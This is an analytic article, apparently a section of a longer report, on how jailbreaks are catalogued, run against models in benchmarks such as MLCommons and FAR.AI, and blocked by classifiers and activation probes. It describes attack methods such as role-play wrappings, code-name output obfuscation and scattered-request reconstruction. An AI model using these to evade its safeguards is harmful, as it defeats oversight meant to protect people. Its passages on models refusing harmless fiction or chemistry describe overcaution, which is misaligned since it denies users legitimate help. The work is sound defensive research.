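The collection also contains only English-language papers, so it misses anything that attackers share privately or that researchers publish in other languages. Some attacks from informal communities do reach papers, but the record of their origins is unreliable. In a sample of 100 attributions, 14 were wrong, often because they credited the first academic paper to study an attack that had started in an online community.

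The audit also covers only public benchmarks. AI developers and security companies have private test suites, and some of these may well include service disruption, so the finding doesn't show that nobody tests the other 18 cells. The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company with a commercial interest in people worrying about such gaps. However, they have released the taxonomy and the data, so others can redo the count.

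### Sorting for a repeatable test

MLCommons built its taxonomy to run a benchmark, and it is much smaller, with 17 leaves in eight categories and four families. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that it sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the kind of harm intended. They consider lists organised by harm, such as OWASP's, too coarse for testing. A developer who learns only that a model failed under "policy evasion" can't tell whether to work on role-play or on encoded text.

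MLCommons can give each attack exactly one place because every branch of the taxonomy divides attacks by a single criterion. If one level divided them partly by format and partly by strategy, a role-play written in code would fit in two places. Each category must also contain prompts that a tester can run, which keeps out vague entries such as "indirect reasoning abuse". MLCommons can add a leaf for a new kind of attack but should not move the old attacks, because moving them might change a model's score in a category from one year to the next even if the model had not changed.

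*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to the taxonomy leaf that matches its dominant mechanism. The benchmark includes attacks from every category, but not from every leaf.

These rules make the results easier to compare, but they exclude attacks that take several messages, attacks that switch languages, and prompt injection through documents or tools. They also exclude prompts that combine techniques so evenly that none dominates, which Maple and colleagues reserve for future versions. The much larger taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues has just one leaf for hybrid jailbreaks and one for composite prompt injections. The thin coverage of combined techniques seems like a serious gap in both taxonomies, because an attacker has no reason to stick to one technique, and someone who has a list of them can easily try two at once.

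### Sorting by the defence that failed

A developer whose model has failed a test may care more about which safeguard to repair than about the name of the attack. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) propose sorting attacks by the safeguard they get past. They imagine four checkpoints, two for the user's request and two for the model's answer. In each pair, one looks for suspicious wording and the other considers the text's purpose. The bakery customer's short story would be an attack on the checkpoint that judges the purpose of a request.

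They designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 tests on three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Their main measure, a weighted attack success rate, gives partial credit when an answer leaks some of the forbidden help. This rate was 13% for techniques aimed at the wording of the request and between 72% and 79% for those aimed at the two output checkpoints. Across all tests, the weighted rate was 52.7%, compared with 22.6% when each test was counted simply as a success or a failure.

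The tests don't show which safeguard failed, so they don't establish that developers should work on their output checks. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju decided in advance which checkpoint each technique was aimed at, and then saw only the model's reply. A harmful answer that reaches the user has got past every checkpoint, including the ones that read the request. It is also unclear whether the checkpoints are really separate. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call their pipeline "a useful abstraction" and point out that refusal training affects how a model behaves at every stage.

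The idea would work better inside a company. A developer can check the logs to see whether the input classifier, the model or the output classifier stopped each attack, and sort the attacks by the layer that stopped them. The list would apply only to that system, and only until the developer changed one of the layers, so it could supplement a general taxonomy but not replace it.

### How detailed should a list be?

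Jailbreak taxonomies vary widely in detail. MLCommons has 17 lowest-level categories, while Iyer and colleagues have 316 for jailbreaking alone. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists 50 strategies in seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. Each count depends on how different two attacks must be to be listed separately, so none is the true number of jailbreaks.

If a list is too fine, each rewording becomes an entry. A catalogue that listed the bakery's short story and radio play separately would soon need entries for poems, operas and every other format, and the bakery would learn nothing new from them. Fine distinctions are also harder to apply consistently. In the audit by Iyer and colleagues, the two experts agreed on 86.1% of cells but only 70.4% of leaves, and the two AI models agreed on 63% of leaves.

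Finely divided lists also need more attempts to test. Suppose a tester can make 5,000 attempts and spreads them evenly across a list's leaves. With 17 leaves, each gets about 294 attempts, enough to measure a 10% success rate to within three or four percentage points, but with 507 leaves, each gets only about ten. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail on all ten attempts about a third of the time, and the tester would wrongly record the model as safe against it.

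If a list is too coarse, however, one entry can cover a hundred attacks. Even in the 507-leaf taxonomy, 60 leaves each contain ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, contains 126. A tester who tries one of them and marks the entry as tested has learned little about the other 125. Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing this leaf into four, according to how the attacker makes the image, and plan to divide other large leaves similarly. The benchmark count would stay the same, because the new leaves would remain in the same cells.

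A reasonable rule is to put two attacks in the same entry if one repair would stop both. The short story and the radio play probably belong together under this rule, but a short story and a cipher probably don't. A developer often can't tell whether a repair will stop both attacks before trying it, so the level of detail has to be set partly from test results. If about half the attacks in an entry fail against a model and the rest succeed, the entry is probably too coarse.

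## How are attack libraries used to test a model before release?

An entry in a taxonomy, such as "role-play", becomes a test only when someone combines it with a harmful request, sends the result to a model and judges the answer. A developer with an attack library can do this thousands of times before a release, using a chosen set of harmful requests. It then computes how often the attacks succeeded, repairs the safeguards that failed and runs the test again.

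The bakery could do this before replacing its chatbot. Suppose it has 20 secrets, including the lemon cake recipe and the price it pays for flour. It asks the new chatbot for each secret once plainly and once with each of ten attacks, making 20 plain requests and 200 disguised ones. If the chatbot reveals the secret in response to one plain request (5%) and 30 disguised ones (15%), the attacks have added ten percentage points to its failure rate. Without the plain requests, the bakery couldn't tell how much of the 15% was due to the attacks.

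Two studies from 2026 show how much work each step takes at full scale. Maple and colleagues ran the MLCommons benchmark on eight open-weight systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, describes attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Both studies tested models that had already been released, but a developer can follow the same steps before a launch.

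### Choosing the goals

A goal is useful for testing jailbreaks only if the model would normally refuse the plain request, because otherwise the attack has no refusal to overcome.

Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, and sent them to 12 AI systems. They kept the prompts that produced an unsafe answer from at least two systems, a sign that the request was harmful enough to matter. They then ranked these prompts by how many systems had answered safely and took the top 75 in each of 11 categories of harm. Two people picked the 24 clearest in each category, which gave 264 "seed prompts". Most systems therefore answered a typical seed prompt safely, but a few did not.

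FAR.AI's 360 goals cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical requests for information with little legitimate use, so an attacker can't make them acceptable by leaving out the motive. Outside specialists reviewed the technical goals and disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where industry and teaching use many of the same procedures.

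To check that the models refuse these goals, Timm and colleagues sent each goal to each model ten times without any attack. Claude Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with one goal, and Grok 4.5 complied with 15. All four models therefore had refusals that an attack could overcome.

### Applying the attacks

Published attacks often have several settings for the tester to choose between. Maple and colleagues tried each attack with a range of settings on about 15 practice prompts and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. They left the practice prompts out of the results, since an attack tuned on a prompt will probably do unusually well on it. They couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Some papers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and some of the attacks are several years old and may work less well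 on newer models.

They also included Qwen 2.5 7B among the eight systems in the final test, even though it was one of the three models they had used to choose settings and had helped to write the prompts for one of the attacks. Its result may therefore look worse than it should. Other testers could easily make the same mistake. A developer would have a similar problem if it tuned its attacks on its own model and then ran them on a competitor's.

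FAR.AI assembled its attacks from 67 building blocks, most of which it adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. It rewrote them because developers often patch the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, while the mechanism may still work in a new form. The building blocks are of four kinds:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request;
- 21 augmentations, which strengthen it, for example by appealing to a false authority;
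- 17 transforms, which change its form, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image;
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply.

An attack uses one core strategy, any number of augmentations, and at most one transform and one follow-up. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, so they alone allow about two million combinations. Timm and colleagues count over 100 million valid variants in total. This usefully extends the taxonomies in the previous section, which contain little about combined techniques.

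Nobody can run 100 million variants, so FAR.AI tested two samples. A program assembled 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled another 500 from building blocks that tend to work in practice. Both samples covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

Both studies test models against a fixed list of attacks, but models ranked differently when attackers could adapt over several messages, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

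### Collecting the responses

A fair comparison requires the same settings for the plain request and the attack. Results also depend on how much of the product the tester attacks. MLCommons sent prompts to open-weight models, so its results mostly reflect refusal training. FAR.AI used the companies' paid interfaces, where classifiers may block a request before it reaches the model. A developer would want both kinds of result, because a strong filter can hide how easily the model itself complies with attacks.

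Collecting responses also takes many attempts. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 variants on all 360 goals and four models would take 2.16 million, so Timm and colleagues reduced the number by testing in three rounds. In the first round, they tried each variant on eight goals per domain and kept it for that domain if it succeeded on at least four. The second round used 24 different goals and again required success on at least half. They then ran the surviving variants on all 72 goals in the domain. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

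The first round needs only 240,000 attempts and should discard few good jailbreaks. A variant that succeeds on each goal with an independent probability of 75% has about a 3% chance of failing on five or more of the eight goals.

### Judging the answers

Neither study could have people read every response, so both used language models as judges and checked a sample against human labels.

MLCommons's judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it would help someone carry out the act. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe. If the bakery's chatbot scolded the customer for asking and then gave the full recipe, its answer would score 0 and 2 and count as unsafe. An answer that endorses a crime without giving any useful detail is also unsafe, so MLCommons's unsafe-response rate counts more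 than the attacks that obtain forbidden help.

FAR.AI's judge rates how fully the answer complies, how relevant it is to the goal, and how much of the harmful information on a checklist it contains. An attack succeeds only if the answer passes all three tests. The judge does not check whether the information is correct.

| | MLCommons | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with human labels | 859 | 600 |
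| Safe answers the judge called harmful | 37.9% | 2.3% |
| Harmful answers the judge called safe | 16.4% | 23.6% |

The two judges tend to make opposite kinds of errors. MLCommons chose its judge to miss few harmful answers, even though it raises more false alarms. This makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because staff can read the flagged answers and discard the false alarms. FAR.AI's judge seldom raises a false alarm, which suits a study that publicly ranks companies, but it misses nearly a quarter of the successful attacks.

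The human labels are imperfect too. Nine people labelled the first 40 of MLCommons's answers and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe, but a single person labelled the remaining 819. FAR.AI initially found that its judge missed 28.5% of successful attacks. Reviewers then re-examined the 84 cases where the judge and the human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge in 18 of them, which lowered the miss rate to 23.6%. Because nobody re-examined the cases where the judge and the label agreed, the review could only improve the judge's score.

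### Repairing and rerunning

After a failure, the developer changes the model's refusal training, a classifier or some other safeguard, and tests again. It should rerun the whole library, because the change may block the attacks that prompted it while others get through. In FAR.AI's tests of two successive Grok models, the expert-composed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. A tester who reran only the biology attacks would have concluded that the newer model was safer overall.

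The rerun should also include goals that the developer did not use in the repair. Otherwise, the developer may think the model has become more resistant to the attack when it has only learned to refuse the goals used in the repair.

Repairs can also cause false positives, where the model refuses harmless requests. A chatbot that refuses every question about cake would keep the recipe secret but be useless to the bakery. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 attack prompts written by experts, pairs each prompt with a harmless version and reports how often models refuse the harmless ones. Neither MLCommons nor FAR.AI reports a similar figure, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability.

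### What developers do before release

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These tests can be hard to compare. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor. That comparison shows whether the safeguards have improved, but a model can be much better protected than a weak predecessor and still be easy to jailbreak.

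Google DeepMind describes its testing only in general terms. Rohin Shah, who directs its work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, told WIRED that the company does "extensive red teaming and evaluations across severe misuse risks" and uses several layers of protection during development and after release. Readers can't tell from this description how much of the work relies on fixed lists of attacks and how much on people looking for new ones.

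Developers also bring in outside testers. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Xander Davies leads a team that looks for universal jailbreaks. By his talk in December 2025, the team had worked with most of the leading developers for two years, including with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

The team found a way past the safeguards of every leading model it tested, so the useful measure was how long this took. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Testing with a fixed list of attacks can't measure this time, because the list contains only attacks somebody has already found. However, the time depends on the testers' skill, so another team might get quite different results.

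The three kinds of testing complement each other. Developers can easily run a library on every candidate version of a model, which frees the experts to look for attacks it lacks. Outsiders have less reason to judge the model leniently. Developers can then add the attacks these people find to the library. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template for later tests. They think the strongest safeguards they tested resulted from more than a year of such work, beginning with the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025.

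Test results can also, in principle, affect when a developer releases a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions one developer that delayed a launch until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards.

### What MLCommons found

MLCommons's main measure is the resilience gap, the share of safe responses before the attack minus the share under attack. Across the eight systems, safe responses fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

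Almost all of this average gap comes from the three smaller models. Their gap averaged about 21 points, which implies that the five larger models averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests.

A negative gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. The model may have failed to understand a disguised request, the judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer, or the model may have recognised the form of the attack and refused whatever it contained. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. They also warn against treating the fall from the 19.8-point gap in an earlier version of the benchmark as progress, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge have all changed.

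The type of attack made a large difference. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. MLCommons left a twelfth attack out of the analysis because the judge couldn't handle it, so one of the taxonomy's eight categories has no result.

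The attacks also removed much of the difference between kinds of harm. The table shows the two categories with the largest gaps and the two with the smallest.

| Category of harm | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe before attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
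| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Maple and colleagues suggest that models refuse plain requests about violence and weapons so reliably that an attack has more refusals to overcome. This is plausible, but the samples are small. Each category had 24 seed prompts, each sent to eight systems, for a total of 192 plain requests, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

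### How much of the gap comes from the judge?

The judge's errors make these results harder to interpret. On the 859 answers used to check it, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% in the main test, even for models that never gave an unsafe answer. It reported 18.65%, so its false-alarm rate must have been much lower in the main test, perhaps because that test contained more plain refusals. This is reassuring, but it also means that we can't use the published error rates to correct the results.

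If the judge had the same error rates with and without an attack, its random errors would make the reported gap smaller than the true one. But Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge than answers to plain requests. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers to plain requests and 12% of safe answers to attacks. It would then report a gap of nearly seven points even if the attacks had no effect. Such false alarms could also help explain why the rates under attack are so similar across categories.

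The 21-point gap for the smaller systems is harder to explain this way, and the difference between role-play and encodings is also large. I would put more weight on these two differences than on the overall average.

 

MLCommons tries to limit judging errors by grading each system relative to a reference system that took the same test. This removes errors that affect all the systems equally, but not those that occur when the judge is harsher on one model's style than on another's. A "Good" grade means only that a system did about as well as the reference.

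### What FAR.AI found

FAR.AI tested its four main models in June and July 2026. The last column shows the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
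| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expert guidance made the attacks much more effective against the two weaker models. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did not tailor the variants to any particular model, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

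The expert's attacks and the random ones tended to succeed in the same places. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains. This suggests that a developer can use a low-effort random search to find where a model is weak, even if the search greatly understates how weak.

The judge probably makes the counts of universal jailbreaks too low. If it misses 23.6% of successes for every jailbreak, one that works on every goal would score about 76%, barely above the threshold for "universal", and one that works on 90% of goals would score about 69% and not count. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so if that rate were the same for every jailbreak, even one that works on every goal would score below the threshold. The rate must vary somewhat, since FAR.AI did find universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. But random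 search found none in biology for any of the four main models, and the judge may be part of the reason.

The judge's miss rate is also unknown for the companies whose models did best, because the human-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and none counted as a successful attack after a second review. Reviewers had at first marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as successful attacks. The judge had labelled all five as failed attacks, and the second review found that the judge was right.

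### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the test to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if none of these jailbreaks, whether already known or easy to discover, reliably produces usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't show that a model is secure, because the standard leaves out many attacks, including all adaptive ones. They consider failure much more informative, since other developers already stop the same attacks with publicly described methods.

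The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support this argument because they show that a developer can meet the standard in a commercial product. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every plain harmful request before the model could answer. That result is much less impressive if the interface also blocks ordinary chemistry questions, but FAR.AI sent only harmful goals, so its test didn't measure how often either product blocks harmless requests.

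Shah, of Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since FAR.AI counts a universal jailbreak in any of the five domains equally. Google also seems to have concentrated on biology. Gemini's interface blocked nearly all the plain requests in that domain, but almost none of those about chemistry and none in the other three. Random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini in biology. But this is only a partial defence, because random search found some in each of the other four domains, and chemical and nuclear weapons are also serious risks.

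### What do the cost estimates mean?

The figures of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The lowest cost per jailbreak was $24, for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each variant on eight requests, then tests only the promising ones on about a hundred. Leaving out biology, this cost $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the eight-request test, the cost rose to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Grok was the cheapest model to jailbreak in both cases.

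All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The figure of over $14,000 for the two strongest models is an estimate based on a search that found no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calculated how common such jailbreaks could be without its search being likely to find one, then the average cost of finding one at that rate. The same figure appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search also failed, so it reflects how long FAR.AI searched more than how strong a particular model is. Because the figure is an average, a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

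### What does zero in 1,000 show?

The 3/*n* rule used earlier for a million ordinary conversations applies here too. If none of 1,000 random variants is a universal jailbreak for a model, then with 95% confidence no more than about 0.3% of all 100 million variants are. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore compatible with up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks for each model, all built from the same 67 blocks.

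There may be far fewer, or none. The expert's 500 failures are some evidence of this, because the same variants did so well against the other two models. But the expert chose the variants deliberately, so we can't apply the rule as if they were a random sample.

The calculation also assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, and it covers only attacks that FAR.AI's program could have assembled. It gives no limit on jailbreaks that use a building block outside the program's 67, or on those that an attacker revises in response to the model's replies.

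A larger random sample would lower the limit, but slowly. To show with the same confidence that no more than one variant in a million works, a tester would need to try about three million variants and find that none worked. At 40 requests per variant, as in FAR.AI's first round, that would take 120 million requests per model. Even then, up to 100 of the 100 million variants might work.

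## How do defences recognise an attack?

When a test finds a working jailbreak, the developer has to make the system block it and similar attacks. Which attacks count as similar depends on what the defence detects. It may detect the form of the attack, such as a role-play or a cipher, or the content, meaning the forbidden help that someone requests or the model produces. A catalogue of attack patterns mostly lists forms, so it offers little help in recognising content.

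### Matching against stored attacks

The simplest defence keeps a list of known attack prompts and blocks any message that matches one. Exact matching stops little beyond the stored prompts, so developers often compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter stores the embeddings of known attacks and blocks any message whose embedding is close enough to one of them.

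Comparing embeddings requires only a corpus of recorded prompts, and a developer can add a new attack in minutes because nothing needs retraining. It is harder to decide how similar a prompt must be to count as a match. If the bakery stores the embedding of the short-story request, a loose threshold will catch the radio play but probably also a parent who wants a bedtime story about a baker, while a strict threshold will let both through. An embedding also combines a request with the text around it, so when a long role-play script surrounds a short request, the match may depend almost entirely on the script.

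### Training the model to refuse

Developers can also train the main model to refuse known attacks, using examples from a corpus or an attack library. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that, in preliminary experiments, this training did not reliably carry over even from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers, which developers can also update without retraining the main model.

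### Why an output classifier can stop an unfamiliar attack

An input classifier checks the attack as the attacker wrote it. It can learn common wrappings from examples, and it can recognise the request inside if the wrapping doesn't obscure it. It may miss an attack whose wrapping is unlike those examples and also hides the request.

An output classifier checks the chatbot's answer. Suppose a customer invents a wrapping that nobody has catalogued and gets the chatbot to write out the lemon cake recipe. The answer still contains quantities and an oven temperature, so a classifier trained to recognise recipes can block it. This can work against new attacks because, although the attacker can vary the wrapping almost endlessly, an attack succeeds only if the answer contains the forbidden help.

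Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did better on jailbreaks built from techniques they had kept out of the training data. They suggest two reasons. The techniques were new to the input classifiers, but the answers they produced were much like those the output classifiers had trained on. The unfamiliar techniques also seemed more likely to damage the model's answers, which may have made those answers look suspicious. The second reason is less reassuring, because a better jailbreak might not damage the answers.

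The attacker can also disguise the answer. If the customer persuades the chatbot to use code names for the ingredients, the recipe may read like notes on gardening. A classifier that sees only the answer may not recognise the recipe, because the code names were set up earlier in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, so their output classifier still relied on the input classifier to catch this kind of disguise.

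### From rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic combine several of these methods in their constitutional classifiers. They start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons forbids purifying restricted chemicals but permits explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted categories are there to limit false positives.

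Language models then turn these rules into training examples:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals.
2. Automated tools rewrite the requests and answers while preserving their meaning. They use translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, using the requests from the first step as goals.

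The catalogue is used only in the second and third steps, where it mostly supplies patterns that the models turn into new instances. To cover a new subject, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and reuse the same attack patterns.

After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. It usually does so in time, but in 1.17% of the 10,000 jailbreak attempts in one check, the model gave out enough information to be harmful before the classifier blocked it.

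In early 2025, this approach reduced the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% with refusal training alone to less than 5% with the classifiers. The test included techniques absent from the training data. However, the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in what appears to be the same set of jailbreaks, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the classifiers work.

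They also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from human red teamers. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Even on a model with no refusal training, only about 16% of the prompts worked, probably because the red teamers had often changed the meaning of the harmful request to get it past the safeguards.

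### What the 2026 version changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, and the model puts them back together. Output obfuscation attacks disguise the answer, as in the example of the code names.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack that combined the two methods and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

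Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. It needed no special training because their existing input classifiers worked well in this role. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to it. The first stage can be oversensitive without blocking anyone, since a flag leads only to a second check.

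The table compares four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
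| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail on the final system. This is encouraging, but there were too few vulnerabilities to rank the three newer systems. If the final system were no better than the earlier design, we would still expect only about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. However, experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for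 the system with two classifiers in sequence.

The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals, which is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the new architecture.

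### Reading the model's activations

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. For each token, it multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

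Training the probe is harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe must score each token as it arrives. Two stories about a baker might have the same opening, but only one goes on to reveal the harmful recipe. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

To deal with this, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm. They also weighted each position's contribution to the training error in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. Training therefore penalises confident false alarms heavily and gives little weight to positions that look harmless.

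The probe was trained on much the same examples as the separate classifiers but made different mistakes, so combining it with a small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. This may be because the activations reflect how the main model has processed a request, including any text it has decoded. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is another reason to use it for the first check rather than the final decision.

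### Signatures and anomalies

Computer security has long faced a similar problem. An intrusion detection system tries to detect attacks on a network by looking for signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, or for anomalies, which are departures from normal use. Anomaly detection seems better suited to new attacks because it doesn't need a catalogue. But in 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson pointed out that few organisations used it on real networks, although researchers had studied it extensively.

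*Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises the six difficulties they identified:

- machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences;
- mistakes are very costly;
- an alarm may not tell staff what is wrong or what to do;
- normal use varies enormously;
- it is hard to evaluate a detector properly;
- attackers adapt to the detector.

Most of these apply at least as strongly to language models. People use general assistants in so many ways that an unusual request is weak evidence of an attack. Attacks are also rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would catch about ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

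A constitutional classifier avoids the first difficulty because it looks for similarities to content that somebody has described. This makes it more like a signature system, but its rules describe both forbidden and harmless content and don't depend on a particular attack. It can therefore still recognise a familiar kind of answer when the attack that produced it is new. It loses this advantage if the dangerous content is itself new and the constitution doesn't describe it.

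### When a model refuses the wrapping

A model that recognises wrappings can appear safer when it is attacked than when it is not. This may be one reason for the three negative resilience gaps in the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers may train their models to recognise the characteristics of jailbreaks and reject such prompts even when the request inside is harmless. If the bakery's chatbot refused to write any stories, it would leak the recipe less often to customers who asked for it in a story than to those who asked for it plainly.

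Refusing prompts with known jailbreak characteristics may do little harm to a model's useful capabilities when those characteristics are strings of gibberish, which few honest users send. Harm is more likely when they are fiction or structured formats, which people use all the time. Role-play and structured formats were also among the most effective attacks in the benchmark, so developers may be most tempted to block the kinds of prompt that ordinary users need.

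A tester could check whether a chatbot is reacting to a request's wrapping or its content by putting harmless requests in the same wrappings. If the chatbot refuses to write a story about a baker, even when the story needs no recipe, it is probably reacting to the wrapping. If it gives a confused answer to a harmless request in code, it may not have understood the code. Maple and colleagues may test refusals of the wrapping and refusals of the content separately in future work.

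### The price in false positives

Defences that recognise content can also refuse harmless requests, because harmless and harmful requests often concern the same subjects. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human red teamers in 2025 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Their improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. An average over all traffic can hide this effect, because most people never ask about chemistry.

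Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers are designed to block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any previous model, accepting a higher rate of false positives. The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. If an attack affects a classifier only slightly, the attacker may get no more than harmless help that would otherwise have been blocked.

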